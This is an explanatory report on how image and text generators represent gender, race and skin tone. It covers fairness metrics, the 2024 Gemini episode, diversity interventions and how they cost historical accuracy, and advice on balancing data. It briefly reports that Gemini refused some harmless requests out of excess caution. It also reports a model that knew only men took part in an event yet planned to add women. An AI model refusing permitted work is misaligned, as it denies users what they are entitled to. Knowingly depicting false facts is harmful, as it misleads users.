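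Gen-4 and Nova Canvas were both nearly balanced overall, with 46.7% and 48.6% men, but Gen-4 almost always followed the stereotype, while Nova Canvas weakened it. Contreras measured this by comparing how far each model's shares and the US labour data were from 50%. Gen-4's distance was 44% larger than the US data's, and Nova Canvas's was 59% smaller. Each model made only one picture per job, so these results are based on about 25 pictures per category.

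Other generators have reversed the real majority instead of exaggerating it. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 pictures per occupation from each version. On average, the share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points too low, depending on the version. Women are 82% of US social workers but were only 22% of those pictured by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They are 48% of scientists but were between 1% and 18% of those pictured. The newest version had the smallest average gap, but the one before it had the largest.

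Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupation names in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), although women make up 47.1% of employed people in the United States. Such a skew is avoidable. In *The Digital Mirror*, 48.4% of Ideogram's pictures for gender-balanced jobs showed women, compared with 3.2% of DALL·E 3's. Ideogram's shares of women were also within the real Finnish range for the other groups of jobs.

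Text models can err in the opposite direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3, an open language model, for stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. The model made the worker a woman more often than US labour data would predict, except in heavily male-dominated jobs.

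Each stage of training after the first made the model more likely to produce female characters. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the original model, enough to raise a 50% share to 76%. Counting groups in the examples used in the first of these later stages would not have predicted this change. Those examples contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

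### Measuring the gap from a chosen reference

Multi-group proportional representation (MPR) measures how far a generator's pictures are from whatever reference someone chooses. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted it from research on search results. It works as follows:

1. Generate many pictures from one prompt and label the people in them by attributes such as sex, age and race.
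2. Choose a reference, such as a balanced set of photographs or census figures.
3. Choose a set of tests. Each test gives every picture a number, such as 1 if it shows a man and 0 if it does not.
4. For each test, find the average in the generated pictures and the average in the reference, and take the difference, ignoring its sign.
5. Report the largest difference.

In symbols, where *c* is a test and *C* is the set of tests:

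MPR = max over *c* in *C* of | average of *c* in the pictures − average of *c* in the reference |

Suppose 80% of the CEOs a generator shows are men. Against a 50/50 reference, the test for men gives |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3 and the test for women gives |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.3, so the MPR is 0.3. Against a reference of 70% men and 30% women, which is close to the US figures, both tests give 0.1, so the MPR is 0.1.

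| Men in the pictures | MPR against 50/50 | MPR against 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 |

With the 50/50 reference, the generator that shows 50% men is the best of the three. With the 70/30 reference, it is the worst. The calculation is the same in both columns, so MPR cannot settle which target is right. (Some versions score each picture as 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, which doubles every result.)

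Jung and colleagues show the effect with a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were all women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an MPR of 0.40 against equal shares and 0.69 against the top 100 Google Images results for the same prompt. A method designed to equalise the sexes cut the MPR against equal shares to 0.03, but the MPR against the Google results was still 0.32.

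The Google results were an imperfect stand-in for history. Changing the reference from equal shares to women only would have raised Stable Diffusion's score by at least 0.5, but changing it to the Google results raised the score by 0.29. The search results, or the software's labels for them, must therefore have included some men.

### The problem of many groups

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a serious gap. If half of the CEOs a generator shows are white men and half are Black women, the pictures match a 50/50 reference for both sex and race, even though white women and Black men never appear. Adding a test for each combination raises the MPR from 0 to 0.25, because each combination should make up 25% of the pictures but makes up either 50% or 0%.

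But the number of combinations of attributes grows quickly. Jung and colleagues give an example in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion groups, so a reliable measurement would need about as many pictures as there are people on Earth. Even with far fewer groups, some will be missing by chance. If a perfectly balanced generator made 100 pictures of people from 100 equally common groups, about 37 of the groups would not appear.

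Jung and colleagues prove that the possible error in a measured MPR shrinks with more pictures and grows with a more complex set of tests. They therefore suggest simpler tests, such as small decision trees that consider only a few attributes at a time. Simpler tests make the measurement more reliable but may miss a group defined by a combination of many attributes.

Jung and colleagues' experiments show why at least some combinations matter. Fair Diffusion, a method that adjusts only gender, reduced the average MPR for gender across several occupations from 1.18 to 0.27, on the doubled scale that runs from 0 to 2. When the tests also covered age and race, the average fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. Jung and colleagues retrained the model to reduce the largest gaps directly, and kept a record of earlier gaps so that correcting for race would not undo a correction for gender. Their method lowered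 the average to 0.08 for gender alone and 0.25 for all three attributes. The reference was a balanced set of photographs, so these results measure only how close each method came to equal shares.

### Asking the user for a target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, describe a system that lets the user state the target, which can be equal shares, US or world statistics, or any other mix. If the target requires statistics, a language model looks them up and records its sources and its confidence in them. The system then rewrites the prompt for each group and divides the pictures to match the target. For a target of 60% and 40%, it would make 60 out of 100 pictures with one version of the prompt and 40 with the other.

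Fixing each group's count in advance avoids a weakness of language models, which struggle to draw random samples from a stated distribution, according to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026). One of the paper's tasks is to write image prompts that follow US Census shares. Random draws by ordinary software can also miss the target in small sets. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) presents an interface in which users set the mix and the program draws a label for each picture. With a 50/50 target and ten pictures, such draws produce exactly five of each only about a quarter of the time.

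Nizam and Davis tested their system on 30 occupations and six other prompts. Without it, the main image model showed 69% of people in high-status jobs with the second-lightest of six skin types, and fewer than 2% with either of the two darkest. With an equal target, these shares changed to 27% and 30%. Nizam and Davis measured error as the sum of the squared differences between the actual and target shares of light, medium and dark skin. Averaged over all the occupations, it fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

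Two earlier methods raised the error above its uncorrected level, to 0.378 and 0.335, because they produced mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis explain that training captions often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little.

The main experiments used equal, moderately uneven and extreme targets, so they do not show how accurately the system would reproduce real occupational statistics. Such statistics also usually describe race, whereas Nizam and Davis measured skin tone, which can vary widely among people of the same race.

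If the language model finds no reliable statistics, the system defaults to equal shares of the six skin types. It also used equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime". Arrest statistics exist, but Nizam and Davis considered them an unsuitable target because they partly reflect policing. Users can choose another mix, but the default reflects the designers' judgement.

### Comparing pictures with the US Census

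Mucher and colleagues compared pictures from three image generators with US Census figures. Their prompts used proxies, which are details that correlate with race, without mentioning race itself. The proxies were 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, in prompts such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles". US courts have long accepted similar proxies as evidence of discrimination in employment and housing. Each generator made 100 pictures per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the people in them by race.

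The researchers used the total variation distance to measure how far the racial mix in the pictures was from the Census figures. This distance equals MPR when the tests include every possible set of racial groups. If the Census figures were 60% white and 40% Black but the pictures showed 90% and 10%, the distance would be 0.3.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
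|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

All three generators showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the Census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. The generators did best with surnames clearly tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, for which every distance was below 0.1.

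Stable Diffusion's images were furthest from the US Census figures but had the widest range of skin tones. They also included a higher proportion of Asian people than the US population does, which might bring them closer to the world population. A school that wanted local accuracy could therefore rank the generators differently from one that wanted variety.

The averages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose occupations, places and surnames that were common in each racial group. The classifications are also uncertain, because an invented person has no true race and the researchers could only compare opinions about appearance. On 300 pictures, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.786 between two human raters and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini.

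Agreement was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. Hispanic people can have any skin colour or facial features, and 59% of the disagreements were over whether someone was Hispanic or white. If Gemini mislabelled 10% of the pictures for a prompt, the distance could change by up to 0.1, so the 0.002 difference between Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast is meaningless. Stable Diffusion's larger gap is harder to explain by classification errors alone.

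Mucher and colleagues do not recommend matching the Census. They warn that a US public body could face a constitutional challenge if it required developers to meet set racial shares. They report the differences in their audit and leave schools and other buyers to decide which ones matter.

### Characters with no population to match

Talking animals in children's stories have no real-world gender ratio for a model to match. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study in which six language models continued a story about an animal that says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The researchers varied the animal and the setting and collected 23,800 responses. Of the characters, 57% were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female.

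The male share was 41%, but about 95% of characters with a gender were male, so a check of the male share alone would miss the problem. Cats had the highest female share, at only 7%. Instead of female characters, GPT-5.1 produced mostly male ones (65%), while OLMo 3 produced mostly neutral ones (85%, with 12% male). OLMo 3 was also the model that favoured women in stories about workers, so a model's skew in one setting may not carry over to another.

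Existing stories could serve as a reference, but they are skewed too. An earlier analysis of 300 popular children's books found that most kinds of animal were usually male, except cats, ducks and birds. When 1,300 people completed similar stories, they made every kind of animal male more often than the books did. An equal split between male and female is easier to justify for animal characters than for construction workers, because it would not misstate any fact about a workforce.

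In text, a writer can also leave gender out. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers try to avoid bias by encouraging gender-neutral characters. This left almost no female characters in these stories, though neutrality could be a reasonable target if it replaced male and female characters alike.

### What developers report

OpenAI's 2025 system card, a safety report that accompanied GPT-4o's image generator, includes several measures of representation. The table shows the results for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor".

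| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

OpenAI scales entropy so that 0 means everyone belongs to one group and 1 means equal shares. A single set of pictures with 79% men would have an entropy of 0.74, far above the reported 0.27, probably because OpenAI measures entropy separately for each prompt. GPT-4o showed only one gender in all 20 attempts for 54% of the prompts, so the overall share of men doesn't show how little gender varied within individual jobs.

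OpenAI says that these measures do not imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wants the images for open prompts to reflect the user's location. But it also planned to use higher entropy as a key sign of progress on gender, and entropy is highest when the shares are equal. When prompted for a construction worker, a generator that matched the 4% share of women in that job in the US would score only 0.24, and would have to depart from the statistics to score higher.

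For prompts with a fixed answer, such as "the founding fathers", OpenAI instead measures how often the people in the images have the expected attributes. The score was 97% for GPT-4o and 92% for DALL·E 3.

OpenAI's more recent reports, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, cover how well safeguards stop pictures that break the company's rules, but give no figures for gender, race or skin tone. Anyone who wants to know whether the newer models are closer to a particular target has to generate and classify pictures themselves.

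## Why do diversity instructions cause factual errors, and what reduces them?

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that requests for Nazi-era German soldiers produced images of racially diverse groups, and that requests for the US Founding Fathers produced images of people who were not white. The images went viral, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

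*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which Google published the next day, describes two faults. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for requests that should not show a range. Google wanted a range because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

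Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, did not say how the company did the tuning. Google may have added hidden words to users' prompts, trained the model further, or both. Any of these can cause the same error.

### One rule for two kinds of prompt

A prompt such as "someone walking a dog" leaves the generator to choose the person's ethnicity, whereas "a German soldier in 1943" almost entirely determines it. Neither prompt mentions ethnicity, so a rule that adds variety whenever the user has not named an ethnic group will treat them alike. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the German army that the wording does not supply.

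Suppose the rule picks one of four ethnic groups at random for each person. On the open prompt, each group makes up 25% of the people on average, as the developer wanted. On the fixed prompt, an average of 75% of the soldiers belong to the wrong group, and only one in 256 pictures of four soldiers gets all four right.

Many prompts fix one attribute and leave others open. "Pope" fixes the person's sex but not their age, so a system has to decide on each attribute separately. Prompts about recent events can also fix an attribute. Jung and colleagues argue that a measure of representation should not penalise a generator for showing only men when the prompt asks for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup.

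A system that checks each prompt before adding variety can still make two kinds of mistake. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are fixed, and the check is right 95% of the time for both fixed and open requests. It will wrongly add variety to 10 fixed requests and wrongly withhold it from 490 open ones. The 10 mistakes are much easier to notice, because an Asian soldier in a 1943 German uniform is visibly wrong in a single picture, unlike a white man walking a dog. This may be why too much diversity caused a scandal within weeks, while hundreds of pictures are needed to show that there is too little.

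### Three places to change the mix

Developers can change who appears in the pictures before, during or long before generation.

| Method | What it changes | How it can take account of context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | The words that reach the generator | A language model can read the whole prompt first |
| Steering | Each step of generation | Another program has to determine when to steer |
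| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | The generator itself | Only through the prompts and targets used in training |

Prompt rewriting might turn "a doctor" into "a female Indian doctor". A simple script can add such details at random, but a language model can also check whether they make sense.

Steering changes how the image is generated and leaves the prompt unchanged. Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step. Fair Diffusion, the best-known steering method, adds a second influence that pushes the picture towards one group and away from another. According to Jung and colleagues, it uses a lookup table to push towards smaller groups and away from larger ones. If a developer applies this to every prompt, it is as likely to change the sex of a pope as that of a chief executive, even though all popes have been men.

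Fine-tuning continues the generator's training, for example with a penalty when the mix of people in its pictures departs from a target. Reinforcement learning scores the pictures and trains the generator to produce more of the kinds that score highly. Both methods avoid an extra step when someone uses the generator, but they also leave no separate stage for checking the prompt.

### The cost in historical accuracy

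Wan, Wu and colleagues published the first systematic measurement, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), a few months after the Gemini episode. They tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which newer generators have since replaced. They compiled 756 cases, each consisting of a historical event, a role in it, and the racial groups or sexes of the people who had that role. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the groups using Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

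The researchers asked for pictures of the people in each role, with and without one of two diversity instructions. The first instruction asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The second added the condition that anyone could have the role, whatever their race or skin colour. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups.

A picture's accuracy score is the share of the seven groups that are correctly present or absent. If everyone at an event was white but the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven groups are right, so the score is 71%. The table gives the results for race with DALL·E 3. Where two figures appear, the first is for the shorter instruction.

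| Instructions | Accuracy | Racial groups in excess of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6%, 56.4% | 2.0, 2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8%, 62.9% | 1.5, 1.6 |
| With facts from a language model's memory | 66.1%, 60.9% | 1.5, 1.8 |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6%, 69.5% | 1.0, 1.0 |

The diversity instructions lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Stable Diffusion lost 3 to 5 points. (The results for gender are less reliable, because one row is identical for both generators in every figure, which suggests a copying error.)

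DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without a diversity instruction, showing on average 1.3 more racial groups than were present. Some of that excess may come from the software that labelled the faces, since one mislabelled face in a crowd is enough to add a group.

In the last three rows, a language model prepares the final prompt. Wan and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning could fail even when the model had the facts. In one case, the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then generated a plan to add women because of the diversity instruction. For race, the method recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, although Wan and colleagues present it as a failure.

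Looking up the facts first worked best, and made the pictures more accurate than those generated without a diversity instruction. However, the test favours this method because the researchers retrieved the facts with the same kind of Wikipedia search they had used to create the answer key, so an error in the source could count as a correct answer. They also tested only historical events, so the results do not show whether a generator that looks up facts would still vary the people in open prompts.

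### Scoring too little and too much diversity

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents DivBench, a benchmark of 60 prompts for image generators. Of these, 20 are open ("farmer"), 20 fix a gender ("pope", "actress") and 20 fix a race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). The mix is needed because a generator that always varies people could score well on open prompts alone, as could one that never does on historical prompts alone. Each generator makes 100 pictures per prompt, and another AI model labels the people in them by two genders and four racial groups.

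DivBench borrows two measures from search engines:

- Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the pictures. It falls when there is too much diversity.
- Recall is the share of the groups that belong in the pictures that actually appear. It falls when there is too little.

If a generator shows both men and women as popes, its precision for gender is 50% and its recall is 100%. If it shows only men as farmers, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 67% in both examples. As written, the formulas count which groups appear, not how often, so a generator that showed 99 male farmers and one female farmer would score 100%.

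Nearly all of the nine generators had high precision. Recall varied much more, and Stable Diffusion, Imagen 3, Flux and DALL·E 3 all showed too narrow a range of people. Adobe's Firefly instead had the highest recall, but it also added people who did not fit the prompt. It still had the best F1 because that score weights both errors equally. A company mainly concerned with avoiding another Gemini episode might rank the generators differently.

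Friedrich and colleagues then tried three ways to diversify Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first was a simplified Fair Diffusion that steered generation at random, regardless of the prompt. The other two first asked a language model, Llama 3, to complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt. They repeated this several times and took the majority answer, which should include every group for "CEO" but only men for "pope". One method then used the answer to steer generation, and the other used it to rewrite the prompt.

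Prompt rewriting had the highest precision, recall and F1. Context-aware steering had the second-highest precision and F1. Random steering had lower precision because it also changed people in fixed prompts. All the methods had a higher F1 than Stable Diffusion 3.5 alone.

Rewriting probably works well because it adds the missing knowledge to the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that generators handled "firewoman", which names the person's sex, better than "pope", which only implies it. A prompt rewritten to specify a male pope no longer depends on what the generator has learned about the Catholic Church.

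Sixty prompts are too few to settle how the methods would perform in everyday use, and some of the labels are doubtful. "Olympic medal winner" is listed among the prompts that specify a racial group, although Olympic medallists come from every racial group in the test. A generator that correctly varied the medallists' race would therefore score lower on precision.

### Knowing a statistic without applying it to everyone

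A model should be able to state which group has the highest poverty rate without assuming that a particular member of that group is poor. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities with 19 US statistics on matters such as income, crime and health. In the factual questions, the model has to name the group with the highest or lowest rate. In the scenario questions, it has to say, for example, which of four invented people is most likely to have shoplifted, and it should choose no group more often than another.

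They prove that accuracy and variety conflict when a model answers the same question many times. If *k* groups are possible and the model gives the correct one with frequency *a*, its answers are most varied when it spreads the wrong ones evenly. The highest possible entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

[−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

With four groups, a model that is always right has an entropy of 0, and one that is right 90% of the time has an entropy of at most 0.31. A model can reach an entropy of 1 only by guessing at random.

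But this limit applies to a single kind of question. A model can be accurate on factual questions and even-handed in scenarios if it can tell the two apart. The six language models that Huang and colleagues tested mostly could. GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the factual questions about gender and 55% of those about race, and scored over 96% for fairness in the scenarios.

The four image generators did much worse on facts, with average accuracy between 36% and 44%, where guessing would give 37.5%. These scores are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they seem, because the prompts asked for a portrait of "a person representing" the highest rate of something. A generator could get a perfect score only by always drawing the group with the highest rate, which for crime or poverty would be a stereotype.

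The fairness score also gives full marks to a generator that shows the same mix of people for the highest and lowest rates, even if that mix is all men. Midjourney's 99% for gender therefore does not mean that its pictures were varied.

One result suggests that looking up facts first can increase stereotyping. When the scenario prompts also stated which groups had the highest and lowest rates, the language models became more likely to pick people from those groups. GPT-4o chose someone from the highest-rate racial group 50% of the time, twice the 25% expected by chance. A fact that corrects a picture of a historical event could make the response to an open prompt more stereotyped, so a system needs to check whether the fact is relevant before adding it.

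### Rewarding variety across a batch

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores one picture at a time, which does not work for diversity, because no single picture can show every group. In July 2026, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, proposed a method that scores sets of pictures instead. It works as follows:

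1. Generate 16 pictures from one prompt.
2. Score every picture for how clearly it shows each target group.
3. Compare the pictures in sets of *k*, and take the best score for each group in a set.
4. Add up the best scores, and reward each picture for how much it raised the total.

In symbols, where r_d(x) is the score of picture *x* for group *d* and w_d is the group's weight, a set's total is

Σ_d w_d · max over *x* in the set of r_d(x)

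If a set of pictures is scored by which groups appear in it, a tenth picture of a white man adds almost nothing to the score, while the first clear picture of an Indian woman adds a lot. If each picture shows exactly one group, a group with share *q* appears in a set of *k* pictures with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose one group makes up 60% of the pictures, another 4%, and *k* is 5. Moving one percentage point from the larger group to the smaller raises the smaller group's chance of appearing from 18% to 23% and lowers the larger group's by about 0.1 points. If all groups are weighted equally, the expected score is highest when they have equal shares.

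Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for a person's face and tested it on 200 occupations. Software that was not used in the training labelled the people in the images. The share labelled white fell from 57% to 27%, while the share labelled Black rose from 3% to 8% and the share labelled Indian rose from 6% to 14%. Scores on automatic measures of picture quality did not fall.

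Variety within each occupation improved much less. The 16 pictures of an occupation included all five racial groups for 19% of occupations, up from 9%. If the generator were equally likely to show each group in every picture, the expected figure would be 86%. Much of the overall balance must therefore come from different occupations leaning towards different groups.

The method does not distinguish open prompts from fixed ones. Onoda and colleagues state that their equal target suits prompts such as occupations, but not prompts whose context implies a particular group. They tested 80 prompts for things such as landscapes and food, and found that the trained model added no more people than before. They did not test prompts that imply a particular group, so their results do not show whether the method would cause errors in images of German soldiers, for example.

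The model learned from prompts for "a person" and applied the change to occupations it had not trained on, so it might also apply the change to historical roles and cause factual errors. An experiment with another generator, FLUX.1-dev, shows how a learned change can worsen an imbalance on other prompts. Its pictures were 91% women for the training prompts but 65% men for the occupations. A rival method that rewards rare groups by counting them raised the share of men in the occupations to 71%, apparently because it had learned to add men. The new method left the share at 65%.

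The formula allows different weights for different prompts. A developer could give "pope" a weight of zero for women, provided that a person or program had first identified the prompt as fixed. Giving men a higher weight might not be enough. In a simulation, the researchers gave one of nine categories eight times the weight of the others, and its share moved back towards an equal one as *k* increased. Training with prompt-specific weights could build context into the generator, but Onoda and colleagues used equal weights for every prompt when they trained the image generators.

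### What developers say about current products

Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, tests in which people try to provoke failures, and clear product principles. It does not explain how the system separates open prompts from fixed ones. Users who dislike a picture can ask Gemini to change it.

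The people in the newer Gemini pictures in Balestri's 2026 test were overwhelmingly white, even though the prompts were open-ended. Google's current models may therefore add much less racial variety than the 2024 version did, at least for simple prompts such as "a person".

In its 2025 report on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI wrote that the model should follow any attributes users specify for a person, even if the result is historically inaccurate. If users don't specify any, it should keep to the facts where history fixes the answer and show a range of people elsewhere. The results suggest that the model could often distinguish these two kinds of prompt. It scored 97% on prompts with a fixed answer. For every open prompt about a group of people, such as three construction workers, it showed more than one gender and more than one race over 20 attempts.

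OpenAI says GPT-4o has saturated the test of fixed prompts, meaning the test is now too easy to measure further progress. The test may have been easy from the start, since DALL·E 3 scored 92% on it but only 65% for race on Wan and colleagues' historical events, many of which are less famous than the founding of the United States. The two tests also score pictures differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

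ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that can reason about a prompt and search the web before it draws. This resembles the fact-finding step that worked best for Wan and colleagues, and it should help with obscure events the generator has not learned about. But OpenAI includes no test of this in that model's safety report or in its September 2026 report on Images 2.5.

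## How should a practitioner choose?

Data that suits one purpose can be wrong for another, so a practitioner has to start with the purpose when choosing between equal and proportionate shares. The six questions below are ordered so that each answer rules out some of the later options.

### 1. What is the output for?

Most outputs serve one of five purposes.

| Purpose | Example | What the mix has to respect |
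|---|---|---|
| A population figure | The share of voters who support a policy | The population's proportions, if necessary through weights |
| A probability | A patient's risk of illness | The outcome's base rate |
| A label | Whether to refer a patient to a specialist | The cost of each kind of error, through the threshold |
| Equal service to each group | Face recognition that works for everyone | Enough cases from every group |
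| A depiction | Pictures of people at work | Historical fact, or a reference distribution that someone has chosen |

If a predictive model has several purposes, it is usually best to build it to estimate probabilities. A hospital with calibrated risk estimates can add them up to forecast how many patients will fall ill, or apply a threshold to label each patient, but it cannot recover the estimates from the labels alone.

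### 2. Is there a real target population, and who is in it?

A developer who knows the population's composition has more freedom in collecting data, because weights can restore the right proportions later. Developers should therefore establish whether they know the composition before deciding on the mix of groups.

Sometimes the population exists but nobody knows its composition. The developer can then report results for each group separately and show how the overall result depends on the unknown shares. For example, a model might be right about 95% of people in group A and 75% in group B. If B makes up between 5% and 20% of the people it will serve, its overall accuracy is between 91% and 94%. That range may be precise enough for a decision. If it isn't, finding out who the users are will help more than further training.

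A system may also be used in places its developers have not studied. Data with broad coverage is then safer than data that closely matches one population, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's tests of California income models in other states suggest.

No population determines the right proportions for invented characters or open requests for pictures, so someone has to choose a reference distribution. The developer should state who chose it and why.

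### 3. Is the recorded base rate accurate, and is it right to use it?

Balancing cannot repair data that measure the wrong thing. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, describe an algorithm for allocating healthcare resources. Its developers wanted to predict patients' needs but trained it on past healthcare costs. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The remedy was to reformulate the algorithm. Equal numbers of Black and white patients would not have solved the problem, because costs would still have been a poor measure of need.

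A developer who suspects the record is inaccurate should therefore correct or replace the measurement before choosing group proportions. If the record is accurate but acting on it would be unjust, it is better to keep the true rate in the data and change the decision.

### 4. Which quantity would balancing change?

Balancing groups can help when a small group has too few examples or follows a different rule. A developer can check this by training on several datasets of the same size, each with a different share of examples from that group. If the group's accuracy hardly changes, as happened with older patients' chest X-rays in the study by Alloula and colleagues, a larger share will not help. If it does change, the developer can use the allocation formula as a starting point for finding the best share.

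Class balancing rarely improves a good model, and Andersen and colleagues recommend moving the decision threshold instead. The main remaining reason to balance classes is to save computing time on a very large dataset.

Joint balancing is suitable for removing a link that will not hold when the model is used, such as the one between snow and polar bears, but not for removing a real and useful link, such as the one between sex and breast cancer.

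### 5. Can the developer collect balanced data and weight them back?

Collecting extra data from some groups and then weighting the results often makes the choice between balance and proportion unnecessary. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study that predicted suicide attempts among US adults. Its survey included extra Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and the researchers then used weights to match the US population. This gave them more cases from the groups of special interest, and they could still describe the whole country.

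The method needs a record of how likely each person was to enter the sample. Whoever collects the data has to keep that record during collection, because nobody can reconstruct it later from photographs copied from the web.

Weighting data back to the population's proportions is nearly always worthwhile for evaluation, but for training it depends on the aim. The weights also restore the majority's influence on a simple model, and the practitioner may have added people from the small group to reduce that influence.

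### 6. Which results would show that the choice was wrong?

Before training, a developer should write down which measures they will use to judge the result. With enough measures to choose from, at least one will usually improve, and it is tempting to report only that one.

| Choice | Result that counts against it | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| More examples from a small group | The group's accuracy does not change with its share | Check its labels and image quality, and look for missing inputs |
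| Equal outcomes | Predicted risks add up to far more cases than occur, and ranking is no better | Train on the original data and move the threshold |
| Joint balancing | Accuracy changes sharply when the old link disappears | Look for another shortcut, or add a fairness penalty |
| Proportionate data | A small group's accuracy is poor, or too uncertain to judge | Collect more cases from that group |
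| Weights | A few people with large weights decide the result | Weight by fewer attributes, or collect more data |
| Equal shares in pictures | The wrong people appear in historical scenes | Check the prompt before adding variety |

When the features cause the outcome, the fairness penalty should replace balancing instead of following it, as Schrouff and colleagues advise.

### Four cases

The answers can differ between training data, evaluation data and outputs, even within one system.

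| Case | Training data | Evaluation data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion classifier | Extra patients with dark skin, with malignant and benign lesions | Enough cases for every combination of skin tone and diagnosis, with weights for the clinic's patients | A risk and a referral threshold |
| Hospital risk score | Outcomes at their natural frequency | Later patients from the same hospital, at the natural frequency | A calibrated probability |
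| Simulated opinion poll | Complete questionnaires from real people in every group | A real survey that played no part in training | Answers weighted to the population |
| Stock pictures of nurses | Women and men of many backgrounds, in nursing and other jobs | Open and fixed prompts, scored against more than one reference distribution | The user's chosen mix, or a published default |

### A skin-lesion classifier

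This system has to label each case "refer" or "don't refer", and it has to work for everyone. According to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models that detect skin conditions often do worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases because their training data contain mostly fair skin and common diseases. Adding images of dark skin and uncommon diseases should help, though the developer should confirm this by varying the mix of training images.

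Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so the developer should not equalise the share of malignant lesions across skin tones. The developer should also check whether any clinic or camera supplied only benign images, as one source in the ISIC collection did. A model could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

A proportionate test set would be nearly useless for measuring sensitivity in the smaller group. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have dark skin and 1% of their lesions are malignant. Among 10,000 patients with one lesion each, only five would have a malignant lesion on dark skin. A measured sensitivity of 90% would then have a standard error of 13 percentage points. With 200 such lesions, the standard error would be 2 points.

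The developer can then use the clinic's real malignancy rates to work out how likely a referred lesion is to be malignant. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 8% of referred lesions would be malignant in a group where 1% of all lesions are, compared with 32% in a group where 5% are. The system should therefore show doctors this probability as well as the label.

A single risk threshold gives patients with the same chance of cancer the same referral decision, but it may detect a smaller share of the cancers in the group where cancer is rarer. A clinic that cares more about equal detection could lower the threshold for that group and accept more unnecessary referrals.

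### A hospital risk score

A model that predicts death within 48 hours should be trained on data in which deaths are as rare as they are in the hospital, because balancing the classes would inflate every predicted risk.

Group balancing can also distort the score, which is easier to overlook. In the town, it raises the illness rate in the data from 12% to 20%, and a model that can't tell the groups apart will learn the higher rate. The developer can avoid this by weighting the groups back to their real shares or by recalibrating the model on ordinary patients. Adding the group as an input also works, and lets the model learn a separate average risk for each group.

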